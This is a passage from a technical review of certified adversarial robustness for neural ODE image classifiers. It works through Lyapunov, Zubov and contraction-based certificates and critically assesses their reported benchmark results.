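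In the general formulation, the image can set the starting state and influence the dynamics. In training, however, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues fix the starting state at zero, so the image enters only as a parameter of the dynamics.

Their robustness theorem follows from the slack argument. A perturbation of at most ε in the maximum norm adds at most Lε to the rate of change of V, where L is a Lipschitz constant, so dV/dt ≤ −κV + Lε. Solving this up to T = 1 shows that the prediction stays correct if

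δ + (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)) ≤ log 2,

where δ bounds the loss that remains at the end for the unperturbed image. With δ = 0.1, κ = 2 and L = 10, this allows ε up to about 0.14.

The theorem assumes that the decay condition holds for the image in question. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it only reduces the penalty at sampled states for the training images. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues leave new images and imperfectly minimised losses to future work. They give no certified accuracy and instead attacked the models with PGD. With pixel changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, LyaNet misclassified 59.0% of the test images and an ordinary neural ODE misclassified 75.7%. On FashionMNIST the figures were 46.3% and 77.9%, but on CIFAR-100 they were 91.1% and 92.8%. The variant that follows trajectories did slightly worse than ordinary training on all three datasets, possibly because its time steps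 were too coarse for the continuous-time theory to apply.

### FI-ODE: proving the condition on a whole boundary

*FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) added the missing verification. (This is a different Huang from the one who traced gradient masking to the solver.) *FI-ODE* kept the Lyapunov loss but concentrated the sampled states on the region the proof depends on, either the boundary of the sublevel set or the whole set. It also limited how sharply the dynamics can respond to the input, since the slack grows with L_f.

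A low loss at sampled states proves nothing about the states between them. The verifier therefore covers the whole boundary with cells around nearby grid points. It computes ∇V·f at each grid point and bounds how much the value can change within the cell. It can get this bound by multiplying a Lipschitz constant by the cell size, or by using CROWN, a tool that bounds a network's output over a box of inputs by enclosing each activation function between two linear functions. CROWN is slower but gives tighter bounds.

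The main test was a simulated Segway, which falls over unless a controller balances it. The differential equation combines the known physics with a three-layer network as controller, and the "input" u consists of 11 physical constants, each uncertain by ±2%. The state has only three coordinates: the tilt, the rate of tilt and the forward speed. V is a quadratic form xᵀPx, with P learned alongside the controller, and the safe set is V ≤ 0.15.

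Huang and colleagues searched for the worst starting states and constants they could find and counted how many of 1,000 trajectories stayed in the safe set. With Lyapunov training and concentrated sampling, the verifier proved invariance for the nominal constants, and all the trajectories stayed inside. With adversarial constants, only 68.9% did. Adding adversarial training raised this to 100%, and the verifier could then prove invariance for the whole ±2% range of constants. That proof took 3,285 seconds, compared with 3.1 for the nominal constants, because the grid also had to cover the constants. A robust linear controller kept 92.8% of trajectories inside under adversarial constants but had no proof of invariance.

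For images, u is the picture and the state is a list of class probabilities. The function

V_y(x) = 1 − (x_y − max_{i≠y} x_i)

is 0 when the right class has probability 1, and it equals 1 exactly on the decision boundary. The sublevel set V_y ≤ 1 is therefore the set of correctly classified states. Every trajectory starts with equal probabilities for all classes, which puts it on the boundary of every class's set at once, and the image decides which way it moves. Huang and colleagues built the vector field from orthogonal layers, which do not stretch distances, so L_f is 1. V has Lipschitz constant √2, and a Euclidean perturbation of 0.141 thus calls for a slack of about 0.2.

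The grid works only if the boundary is bounded, so the state must stay in the set of valid probabilities. Barrier functions ensure this. A barrier function h is positive inside a set and zero on its edge, and the set is invariant if dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The state may approach the edge but must slow down as it does. Unlike a Lyapunov condition, this does not require the state to move towards anything. With h = x_i for each class, the condition becomes f_i ≥ −α(x_i). The velocities must also sum to zero so that the probabilities still sum to one.

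At every state, a small optimisation step replaces the network's velocity with the nearest one that satisfies both constraints. Suppose the state is (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the network's velocity is (−1, 1, 0). The first probability is already 0 and cannot fall, so its velocity becomes 0. The other two velocities then decrease equally until all three sum to 0, which gives (0, 0.5, −0.5). Both constraints hold by construction, without training.

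On MNIST, the certified accuracy was 95.75% for Euclidean perturbations of 0.1 and 81.65% for 0.2. An equilibrium network with a Lipschitz bound reached 83.09% and 50.56%. Another method for equilibrium networks certified 99 of 100 test images at 0.1 but took too much computation to run on the full test set. These perturbations are small, because a Euclidean limit of 0.1 applies to the total change over all 784 pixels. The maximum-norm limit of 0.1 in the MNIST tests of Zeqiri and colleagues allows a Euclidean change of up to 2.8.

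On CIFAR-10 the certified accuracy was much lower. The table gives the results for perturbations of 0.141, with different parts of the method removed.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Lyapunov loss | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |
| Lyapunov loss, limited Lipschitz constant | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
| Lyapunov loss, concentrated sampling | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
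| FI-ODE (all three) | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

The model with no limit on its Lipschitz constant resisted attacks best, but the verifier could not certify it on any image. The limit makes the proofs possible, while concentrated sampling adds less than a point. Even the full model's accuracy under attack is 25 points higher than its certified accuracy, and nobody knows whether it is robust on the images that make up the difference.

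The number of grid points limits the method. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the grid had 41 million points. Using Lipschitz bounds, Huang and colleagues certified 33.46% of images with this grid, 27.40% with 5.5 million points and none with 367,000. On the largest grid, CROWN raised the share to 42.27% but increased the certification time from 2.8 to 240 seconds. Huang and colleagues leave higher-dimensional states to future work.

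### Projection and Zubov's equation

Verification would be unnecessary if the decay condition held by construction, as the barrier condition does in FI-ODE. Manek and Kolter had devised a way to do this in 2019, which Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, take as their starting point. It trains an unconstrained vector field f₀ together with a Lyapunov function V, a network whose architecture makes it convex and positive away from the origin. The model then uses

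f = f₀ − ∇V · max{0, ∇V·f₀ + αV} / ‖∇V‖².

The formula leaves f₀ unchanged where V already falls at the rate αV or faster. Elsewhere, it subtracts just enough velocity along the gradient to make V fall at that rate. With V = x₁² + x₂² and α = 1, a velocity of (1, 0) at the state (1, 0) becomes (−0.5, 0). The condition holds at every state and for any weights, so every trajectory converges to the origin.

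Designers often do not want every state to converge to the same equilibrium. A classifier has to keep its classes apart, and a single equilibrium that attracts everything pulls them together. Many physical systems also converge only from a limited region. For example, dx/dt = −x + x³ carries every state strictly between −1 and 1 to 0, but 1 itself does not move. The formula forces V to decrease at x = 1, so it cannot reproduce the zero velocity there. Harting and colleagues show that the same conflict arises on the boundary of any region of attraction, because trajectories that start on the boundary stay on it.

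Zubov, a Soviet mathematician, found a condition that avoids the conflict. Let W be zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and approach 1 at the edge of a region. That region is exactly the region of attraction if, along trajectories inside it,

dW/dt = −Φ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Φ is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. The factor 1 − W lets the decrease fade to nothing at the edge. In the cubic example, W = x² changes at the rate −2x²(1 − x²), so the equation holds with Φ = 2x², and W < 1 describes the interval from −1 to 1. An ordinary Lyapunov function generally yields only some smaller set inside the region of attraction.

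Harting and colleagues build a variant of this equation into the vector field. Write n for the gradient of V divided by its length. Their model removes the whole component of f₀ along n and substitutes a prescribed one:

f = f₀ − (n·f₀)n − ω(1 − V²)n,

where ω is another trained network, positive away from the origin. Taking the inner product with ∇V gives ∇V·f = −‖∇V‖ω(1 − V²), which is Zubov's equation with V² in place of W in the last factor. Provided that V has no critical point other than the origin, and under some regularity conditions, the region of attraction is exactly the set where V < 1. V need not be convex, so neither need the region be.

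They also prove that the constraint costs nothing in expressive power for the systems it targets. Let the true vector field be continuously differentiable, and three times so near the origin, and let all eigenvalues of its Jacobian at the origin have negative real parts. On any closed, bounded part of its region of attraction around the origin, the model can then approximate it as closely as desired, if the networks can approximate V together with its gradient. The proof constructs a suitable V,

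V(x(0)) = tanh(∫ ‖x(t)‖² dt), with the integral running from 0 to infinity.

In the cubic example this is x²/(2 − x²), which reaches 1 exactly at x = ±1. The theorem shows that good weights exist but does not guarantee that training will find them.

This model is for learning physical systems from recorded trajectories, not for classification, and its input is the starting state. If V is below 1 throughout the range of measurement error around a measured state, the model converges from every state in that range. This guarantees eventual convergence in the learned model, but it does not bound the error at a finite time T, and the true system's region of attraction may differ from the learned one.

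### Zubov-Net: the Lyapunov function as the classifier

*Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (Luo, Zou and Huang, 2025) applies Zubov's equation to image classification. In its model, Zubov-Net, a ResNet-18 feature extractor computes the starting state from the image. Each class i has an equilibrium c_i and a convex function V_i that is zero only at c_i. The model computes W_i = 1 − e^(−V_i) and predicts the class with the smallest W_i at time T. The decision rule and the stability condition use the same functions, whereas SODEF has a separate linear output layer.

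Training penalizes violations of Zubov's equation instead of imposing the equation as a constraint. The penalty, called a "consistency loss", is the square of the equation's error at a state. Training applies it at points along the trajectories and at nearby points where a gradient search finds larger violations. Another loss pushes the regions of different classes apart.

Luo and colleagues prove a certified radius of

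(1 − W_y(x(0))) / (L_φ·L_W),

where L_φ and L_W are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of W_y. This is the starting-state argument from above with c = 1. The proof assumes that the consistency loss is exactly zero at every state, and it seems that no Zubov-Net can meet that condition. V_i is finite everywhere, so W_i is below 1 everywhere, and the prescribed region of each class is the entire state space. Yet Luo and colleagues also prove that a consistency loss of zero would make the regions of different classes disjoint. With two or more classes, both cannot hold. They list the case of an approximately minimised loss as future work, and their comparisons with other models rest on attacks and random image corruptions, not on certified accuracy.

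The consistency loss appears to help a little in practice. Removing it lowered the average accuracy over ten kinds of corruption and attack on CIFAR-10 from 67.05% to 65.69%. In a version without the separation loss, relaxing the equation to an inequality made W fall about twice as fast along trajectories, but average accuracy dropped from 65.72% to 64.33%.

In the main comparison, Zubov-Net averaged 57.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 across two perturbation sizes and five attacks with full access to the model, while the best earlier stability-based model averaged 50.95%. The attacks were too weak for this difference to mean much. Ten steps of PGD left an undefended ResNet-18 with 52.48% accuracy at 8/255 and 51.97% at 16/255, so doubling the perturbation size barely lowered accuracy. Single-step FGSM lowered it more than PGD did. In the LyaNet tests, PGD at 8/255 left a ResNet-18 with under 24%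 accuracy.

Luo and colleagues ran stronger tests with perturbations of 16/255, twice the size used against SODEF. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 6.84% for Zubov-Net, 4.32% for LyaNet and 3.31% for a model with a Manek–Kolter projection. Zubov-Net's accuracy was 23.11% under a transfer attack that used an ordinary neural ODE and a ResNet-18 as substitutes, and 24.91% under the query-only Square attack. Both attacks were more effective than PGD with full access, which left 59.37% at the same size. As with SODEF, this pattern would normally suggest gradient masking, but poorly configured attacks are at least as likely an explanation here because the undefended ResNet-18 also withstood PGD implausibly well.

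The Zubov-Net paper calls AutoAttack an adaptive attack, but AutoAttack runs the same set of attacks on every model, and the main experiments include none designed against the Lyapunov classifier. Most of the accuracy that remains under AutoAttack comes from training on attacked images. Zubov-Net combined with TRADES, one such training method, kept 25.81% accuracy, while the best of three such methods without Zubov-Net kept 25.13%.

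## Contraction in the Euclidean norm and the Lipschitz bound it gives

A certified radius depends on the distance between two trajectories. Contraction theory, which Lohmiller and Slotine set out for nonlinear systems in 1998, analyzes that distance directly, whereas a Lyapunov certificate concerns a single trajectory.

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, argue for this approach. They grant that SODEF and LyaNet did well against attacks but object that neither has a robustness guarantee by design. Their definition of contraction, with rate ρ > 0, allows an additional constant C > 0:

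‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ C·e^(−ρt)·‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

For a model that stops at T = 1, C matters as much as ρ. With C = 10 and ρ = 1, two trajectories may still end up 3.7 times as far apart as they began. A logarithmic norm of at most −ρ rules this out, because it gives C = 1.

### Gradient layers that never expand

The simplest neural ODE with such a guarantee, though a weaker one, has the vector field

f(x) = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b),

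where σ is any non-decreasing activation function, such as ReLU or tanh. Take two states x and y, and write u = Ax + b and v = Ay + b. Then

⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ = −⟨σ(u) − σ(v), u − v⟩ = −Σ_i (σ(u_i) − σ(v_i))(u_i − v_i) ≤ 0.

Every product in the sum is at least zero because σ(u_i) − σ(v_i) never has the opposite sign to u_i − v_i. The one-sided Lipschitz constant of f is therefore at most zero, so the flow map's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for any A, b and T. The argument also holds at each moment if A and b change over time.

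This vector field is the negative gradient of an energy, the sum of φ(u_i) over all coordinates, where φ is an antiderivative of σ. *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (2023) shows in a lemma that the energy is convex because the slope of φ never decreases. Two states that follow the negative gradient of the same convex energy do not move apart.

But trajectories need not move closer together. With ReLU, the velocity is zero wherever all entries of Ax + b are negative, so distances there do not change. Strict contraction requires that the slope of σ stay above some a > 0 and that A send no nonzero vector to zero. The rate is then at least a times the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA. *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks* (Celledoni, Murari and colleagues, 2022) uses the activation max{s, s/2} with orthogonal matrices, which gives a rate of 1/2.

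Celledoni and colleagues use this contraction to offset layers that may expand distances. Running a vector field with Lipschitz constant 1 for a time t′ multiplies distances by at most e^(t′), and running a contracting one for a time t at rate 1/2 multiplies them by at most e^(−t/2). The two layers together do not expand distances if t′ ≤ t/2. On a small problem with points in the plane, they trained 100 networks with only contracting layers and 100 that alternated the two kinds. Median accuracy was 97.33% for the contracting networks and 98% for the alternating ones, but the alternating networks needed a total integration time of only 1.84, compared with 19.82 for the others.

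A deployed network takes finite steps, and a step that is too long can undo the guarantee. Ehrhardt and colleagues illustrate this with dx/dt = −x, where an Euler step of length h multiplies distances by |1 − h|, which exceeds 1 when h > 2. For the gradient layer above, with a σ whose slope is at most 1, the Euler step

x → x − hAᵀσ(Ax + b)

is non-expansive if h ≤ 2/‖A‖². The proof uses the Baillon–Haddad theorem. If V is convex and its gradient has Lipschitz constant ℓ, then ⟨∇V(x) − ∇V(y), x − y⟩ ≥ ‖∇V(x) − ∇V(y)‖²/ℓ. Expanding the squared distance after a step shows that it changes by at most (h² − 2h/ℓ)‖∇V(x) − ∇V(y)‖², which is not positive when h ≤ 2/ℓ. Here ℓ = ‖A‖².

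Training changes A, so the step limit changes too. After every weight update, Ehrhardt and colleagues update an estimate of ‖A‖ with one round of the power method, which multiplies a vector by AᵀA and rescales it. If the limit has decreased, they divide the interval into more steps. The bound then applies to the network that makes the predictions as well as to the differential equation, up to the accuracy of the estimate.

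On 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, the constrained networks of Celledoni and colleagues were more robust to a ten-step PGD attack in the Euclidean norm than a residual network with about twice as many parameters. Ehrhardt and colleagues trained a non-expansive network and a residual network on 30,000 Fashion-MNIST images. Both networks reached 88% to 89% accuracy on clean images, and the non-expansive one was more accurate under a 100-step PGD attack with perturbations below 1. Both papers give a formula for the certified radius, but neither reports certified accuracy.

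Limiting only the vector field's ordinary Lipschitz constant gives a weaker bound than contraction does. Purohit (2023), in *Ortho-ODE*, keeps this constant low by building the vector field from orthogonal convolutions. Even with a constant of 1, Grönwall's inequality allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of 2.72 by T = 1. Accuracy on MNIST under PGD improved for perturbations of 0.2, at 67.86% against 64.89% for an ordinary neural ODE, but fell for perturbations of 0.3, at 11.56% against 13.02%. Purohit chose not to impose contraction at every state because it "can significantly hamper expressive power".

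### Adding rotation and damping

A gradient layer cannot rotate the state. Its Jacobian is −AᵀDA, where D is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes. This matrix is symmetric, so near any given state the layer only shrinks distances along perpendicular axes. Zakwan and colleagues add a rotation by building on Hamiltonian systems, which physicists use to describe mechanical motion in terms of its energy. Their contractive Hamiltonian neural ODE, or CH-NODE, is

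dx/dt = (S − γI)·∇H(x, t), with ∇H = Kᵀσ(Kx + b) + (LᵀL + κI)x.

The energy H is the convex energy of a gradient layer plus a quadratic term that makes it curve upward in every direction. The matrices K and L and the vector b are trained and may vary with time, and κ is a small positive constant. S is a fixed skew-symmetric matrix (Sᵀ = −S), so S∇H is perpendicular to ∇H, and this part of the velocity moves the state along a surface of constant energy. The other part, −γ∇H, pushes the state towards lower energy, where γ is the damping. With γ = 0 the model is an undamped Hamiltonian network, which circulates without contracting.

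If the weights are fixed in time, any positive γ makes the energy fall along each trajectory, but this does not guarantee that trajectories approach each other. In two coordinates, take a matrix S with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the energy H = 0.75x₁² + 0.25x₂². The curves of constant energy are ellipses √3 times longer in the x₂ direction. A state that starts on the short axis circulates towards the long axis, and with little damping it can get further from the origin while its energy falls. The origin is itself a trajectory, so the distance between two trajectories can grow. With γ = 0.2 the logarithmic norm is 0.31, and with γ = 1 it is −0.29.

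### Why enough damping forces contraction

The amount of damping needed depends on how unevenly the energy curves. The Hessian of H, its matrix of second derivatives, is KᵀDK + LᵀL + κI. If the slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1, as those of tanh do, every eigenvalue of the Hessian lies between

c₁ = (smallest eigenvalue of LᵀL) + κ and c₂ = (largest eigenvalue of LᵀL) + ‖K‖² + κ.

When the weights vary with time, c₁ is the minimum over time and c₂ the maximum. Let β = (c₁ + c₂)/2 be the midpoint, and let α = (c₂ − c₁)/(c₂ + c₁) measure how unevenly the energy curves. α is 0 if the energy curves equally in all directions at all states, and it approaches 1 as c₂ becomes many times larger than c₁.

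Zakwan and colleagues prove their theorem with a matrix inequality, but a more direct derivation leads to the same condition on γ. Write the Hessian as βI + E, where ‖E‖ ≤ αβ. The Jacobian of the vector field is then

(S − γI)(βI + E) = βS − βγI + (S − γI)E.

The Euclidean logarithmic norm is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part. The first term has no symmetric part because S is skew-symmetric, and the second contributes exactly −βγ. The third contributes at most its norm, which is at most αβ·√(γ² + ‖S‖²), since ‖S − γI‖ = √(γ² + ‖S‖²) for a skew-symmetric S. Therefore

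μ₂ ≤ −β(γ − α√(γ² + ‖S‖²)).

With ‖S‖ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 1, the right-hand side is −(1 − 0.5 × 1.414), or −0.293. At T = 1 the Lipschitz bound on the flow map is e^(−0.293), about 0.75. The two-coordinate example above has the same α, β and ‖S‖, and its logarithmic norm equals the right-hand side, so these four numbers alone can't give a better bound. Theorem 2 of Zakwan and colleagues gives 0.78 in this case.

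Their Theorem 1 gives the contraction rate as ε, the slack in the condition on γ. A certificate should not use this rate, because it can be too large. If K and L are zero, κ = 0.0004, γ = 1 and ‖S‖ = 1, the theorem allows ε = 0.5, but distances shrink at a rate of only 0.0004. The rate in Theorem 2 scales correctly with the energy.

The bound is negative exactly when

γ > α‖S‖/√(1 − α²).

With ‖S‖ = 1, the damping this requires is as follows.

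| α | Ratio c₂/c₁ | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 7.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 22 |

As α nears 1, the requirement grows without limit. If the energy curves downward in some direction, c₁ is negative and no amount of damping satisfies the condition. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar damped system with a non-convex energy, and proves instead that trajectories stay inside a bounded region. Two trajectories may still move apart within that region, so there is no Lipschitz bound below 1 from which to compute a radius.

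Zakwan and colleagues train the weights without constraints, and after each update they recompute c₁ and c₂ and reset γ so that the condition holds again. The model is therefore contractive whenever training stops. They have not proved that this procedure converges, though it always did in their experiments. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) instead uses a training penalty to encourage contraction in convolutional models.

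### From the contraction rate to a certified radius

From their bound on the flow map, Zakwan and colleagues conclude that a small perturbation of the input does not change the output significantly. The "input" in that bound is the starting state x(0), and they leave the input and output layers out of the analysis. A certificate has to include both. If μ₂ ≤ c at every state, and L_in and L_out are the two layers' Lipschitz constants, the radius formula for a Lipschitz model becomes

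r = margin / (√2 · L_in · e^(cT) · L_out).

Suppose the margin is 3, L_in = 5, L_out = 4, and the flow contributes the factor 0.75 from the example. Then the whole model's Lipschitz constant is at most 15, and the radius is 0.14. Leaving out the two layers would give a radius of 2.83, 20 times too large.

The input layer can also cancel the contraction. If the flow shrinks distances ten times more strongly but training makes the input layer ten times steeper, the same margin gives the same radius. Purohit avoids the problem by assuming that the clean and perturbed images produce nearby starting states. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) includes the input layer's norm ‖A₁‖ in its bound for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers. For an unconstrained neural ODE with a logarithmic norm of about 4.65, *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025)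 gives a Lipschitz bound of 104.6·‖A₁‖ for the input layer and flow together. With the contractive flow above, the bound would be 0.75·‖A₁‖.

The flow's factor takes little computation, since c₁ and c₂ require only eigenvalues and the bound holds at every state. Each new image then requires one run of the model to find its margin.

A model that takes Euler steps needs a version of the bound for the steps. Splitting the Hessian as before shows that one step of length h stretches distances by at most

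√((1 − hβγ)² + h²β²‖S‖²) + hαβ√(γ² + ‖S‖²).

In the example with h = 0.1, the factor is 0.976 per step and 0.79 after ten steps, slightly worse than the exact flow's 0.75. Strong damping can make Euler steps increase distances. With ‖S‖ = 1, ‖K‖ = 1, L = 0 and κ = 0.0004, contraction of the exact flow requires γ to exceed about 25, but at γ = 25 a single Euler step of 0.1 can multiply a distance by 1.5. Zakwan and colleagues leave discretisations that preserve contraction to future work.

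### Results on MNIST

Zakwan and colleagues used these values of h, L, κ and ‖S‖ in their MNIST experiment. Their model has a convolutional input layer, followed by 4, 8 or 12 Euler steps and a softmax output layer. They compared it with a residual network and an undamped Hamiltonian network of similar size, training all three on clean images and testing them on images with random noise. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The two Gaussian columns differ in noise variance, and in the last column the noise turns 20% of the pixels black or white.

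| Layers | Model | Clean | Gaussian, 0.05 | Gaussian, 0.2 | Black or white pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Residual | 97.01 | 63.00 | 52.56 | 42.02 |
| 4 | Undamped Hamiltonian | 94.60 | 31.12 | 26.65 | 23.83 |
| 4 | CH-NODE | 92.38 | 81.30 | 77.69 | 63.84 |
| 8 | Residual | 97.28 | 32.99 | 30.56 | 28.11 |
| 8 | Undamped Hamiltonian | 95.17 | 60.8 | 49.88 | 45.62 |
| 8 | CH-NODE | 89.01 | 86.33 | 81.85 | 72.18 |
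| 12 | Residual | 96.86 | 39.13 | 34.04 | 29.80 |
| 12 | Undamped Hamiltonian | 95.23 | 26.79 | 23.53 | 22.75 |
| 12 | CH-NODE | 89.76 | 85.68 | 80.97 | 72.82 |

At 8 layers, Gaussian noise with variance 0.05 lowered the CH-NODE's accuracy from 89.01% to 86.33% and the residual network's from 97.28% to 32.99%. The CH-NODE did best in every noisy column and worst on clean images. However, the baselines' accuracy varies erratically with depth. With the same noise, the undamped network's accuracy is about 31%, 61% and 27% at the three depths. The figures are averages over ten noisy copies of the test set, and the paper mentions no repeated training runs, so chance in training may account for part of the gaps.

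No certified radius follows from these accuracies. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with variance 0.05 on 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of about 6.3, but it is spread over all directions. It typically moves the image by only about 0.2 along the direction that would change a prediction fastest, whereas an attacker puts the whole change into that direction. Zakwan and colleagues left attacks to future work.

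The guarantee is also weak in this configuration. With L = 0, c₁ equals κ, and the guaranteed contraction rate cannot exceed γ·c₁, which is 0.02 for γ = 50. Eight steps of 0.1 cover a time of 0.8, so the guaranteed shrinkage in distances is at most 1.6%, hardly more than a gradient layer guarantees. The trained flow may contract much faster near real images, but the paper does not measure this on MNIST or list the trained values of γ or K.

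No published work appears to report certified radii or certified accuracy for contractive Hamiltonian neural ODEs. The closest result is for a toy problem with six training points in the plane, where Zakwan and colleagues computed the largest perturbation radius at which the model still classified every point correctly. The radius was 0.7 for the contractive model and 0.21 for an ordinary neural ODE. They do not explain how they computed these radii, and the computation does not use their theorem.

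Such figures are standard for ordinary networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) reports certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on CIFAR-10. The second radius, about 0.141, is also used in *FI-ODE*'s CIFAR-10 tests. According to Brau and colleagues, certifiable robustness requires building models with a known Lipschitz constant and making the resulting certificates large enough to be useful. Contraction in the Euclidean norm meets the first requirement for the flow map. We won't know whether the certificates are large enough until someone computes the margins and layer norms of a trained model.

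## Contraction in the maximum and sum norms

Attacks on image classifiers usually limit the maximum norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any pixel. For an image with n pixels, a Euclidean radius r guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only r/√n, or r/28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The Euclidean radius of 0.1 in the *FI-ODE* tests therefore covers changes of up to 0.0036 per pixel, slightly less than one step on a 0–255 grey scale.

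*Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (Jafarpour, Davydov et al., 2021) points out that a network with a small Euclidean Lipschitz constant can be very sensitive to tiny changes spread over the whole input. For example, a function that adds up 784 pixels and divides by 28 has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1, but if every pixel rises by 0.1, its output rises by 2.8. Its Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is 28, and 28 × 0.1 gives exactly this change. The paper uses this norm for equilibrium networks, whose output solves a fixed-point equation, but the argument applies equally to neural ODEs.

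The formula for the certified radius is the same, except that 2 replaces √2 and every factor is measured in the maximum norm. For a linear layer, the factor is the largest row sum of absolute weights. A layer that averages over the whole image still has the factor of 28, because its row sum is 28. Changing the norm helps when each unit depends on only a few pixels. If a unit depends on nine pixels and its weight vector has Euclidean length 1, its row sum is at most 3.

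The flow's factor, e^(cT), is also easier to compute in the maximum and sum norms than in the Euclidean norm, because their logarithmic norms use row or column sums instead of eigenvalues.

### Two matrices instead of 2ⁿ

A contraction proof has to cover the Jacobian at every state. Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, do this for two models from neuroscience:

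- the firing-rate model, dx/dt = −Cx + Φ(Ax + u);
- the Hopfield model, dx/dt = −Cx + AΦ(x) + u.

C is a diagonal matrix of decay rates, A is the matrix of weights between neurons, u is a constant input, and Φ applies an activation function to each coordinate. The earlier example −3x + tanh(Wx) is a firing-rate model with C = 3I and u = 0.

The firing-rate model has the Jacobian −C + DA, where the diagonal matrix D holds the slopes of the activations. If all slopes lie between d₁ and d₂, the logarithmic norm is largest when each slope is either d₁ or d₂, because it is convex. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ such cases to check, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

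In the maximum norm, two cases are enough. Row i of the Jacobian contributes

−c_i + d_i·a_ii + |d_i|·Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij|,

which contains only one slope, d_i. It is a convex function of d_i, so it is largest at d₁ or d₂. The worst case over all slopes is therefore

max{μ_∞(−C + d₁A), μ_∞(−C + d₂A)}.

In the Hopfield model, slope j multiplies column j, so the same argument works in the sum norm. Davydov and colleagues also derive two-matrix formulas for the Hopfield model in the maximum norm and the firing-rate model in the sum norm. In the Euclidean norm, a single slope affects the whole eigenvalue calculation, so Guglielmi and colleagues needed an optimisation method.

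For example, let C = 3I, let A have rows (0.5, −1.5) and (1, 0.5), and let the slopes lie between 0 and 1. The two logarithmic norms are −3 and −1, so the model contracts at rate 1 at every state, and by T = 1 maximum-norm distances have shrunk to at most 37% of their initial values. The result holds for tanh, ReLU and any other activation with slopes in this range. ReLU has no slope at 0, but Davydov and colleagues prove that it is enough to bound the Jacobian wherever it exists.

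Pruning also preserves this kind of contraction, because removing a connection deletes a term |a_ij| from a row sum, which can only lower the sum. The usual Euclidean condition can fail after pruning. Davydov and colleagues describe a three-neuron Hopfield network with decay rate 1, in which two neurons influence each other with weights 15 and −15. These weights cancel in the Euclidean calculation, and the network satisfies the condition. If one of them is set to zero and the activation is the identity, the remaining system has an eigenvalue of about 1.2 and diverges.

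Many neural ODEs have a hidden layer in the vector field, as in dx/dt = Ax + BΦ(Kx). Each activation's slope then affects several rows, so checking two matrices is no longer enough. For non-decreasing activations, Davydov and colleagues give a looser bound that takes the worst case of each Jacobian entry separately. They also compute the maximum-norm worst case with a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1, but this can take very long for large networks.

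### Choosing the weights

Row sums depend on the units of the coordinates. The system from the first section, with rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1), has a maximum-norm logarithmic norm of 3 although its trajectories converge. Rescaling can correct this by using the weighted norm max_i |x_i|/η_i, in which each off-diagonal entry a_ij counts as |a_ij|·η_j/η_i. With η = (8, 1), the rows give −1 + 4/8 = −0.5 and −1, so the system contracts at rate 0.5 in this norm.

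Davydov and colleagues find the best weights by trying a target value b and asking whether some positive η satisfies

a_ii·η_i + Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij|·η_j ≤ b·η_i for every i.

These inequalities are linear in η, so a linear program can check whether they are feasible for a given b, and bisection on b finds the smallest feasible value. Covering all activation slopes only adds a second set of inequalities. In the Euclidean norm, each step requires a semidefinite program, which takes longer to solve for a problem of similar size. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) takes the Euclidean approach and states its conditions as matrix inequalities. For a linear system with one nonlinearity in feedback, *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited* (2022) reduces a sufficient condition for stability to a convex program once the norm and its weight matrix are fixed. The weight matrix need not be diagonal.

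The smallest value of b can also be computed directly as the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the matrix's "Metzler majorant", which is the matrix with its off-diagonal entries replaced by their absolute values. If the decay rates are positive and the slopes range from 0 to d₂, both neuroscience models contract whenever this number is negative for −C + d₂A. The firing-rate model contracts in a weighted maximum norm and the Hopfield model in a weighted sum norm. If the number is negative for A itself, the activation can be any non-decreasing function, even one with unlimited slope such as max{0, s}², because the weighted sums for A are already negative and a steeper slope makes them more negative.

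For a neural ODE that stops at T = 1, the best rate does not necessarily give the best certificate, because converting back to the plain maximum norm multiplies the bound by the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. In the example, with weights (w, 1) and w ≥ 1, the bound at T = 1 is w·e^(−1 + 4/w). It is 4.9 for w = 8, where the rate is 0.5, but only 4.0 for w = 4, where the rate is zero. Raising w above 4 brings the rate closer to 1 but increases the bound without limit. The unweighted bound (w = 1) is 20, and the true largest stretch is 1.84.

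### The structure theorem

The conditions above show whether a given network contracts. Someone training a network would rather have a formula that produces only contracting vector fields and misses none. Kuang and Lin prove that such a formula exists for the maximum and sum norms. A Lipschitz vector field f is non-expansive in one of these norms if and only if, for some γ ≥ 0,

f(x) = −γx + φ(x),

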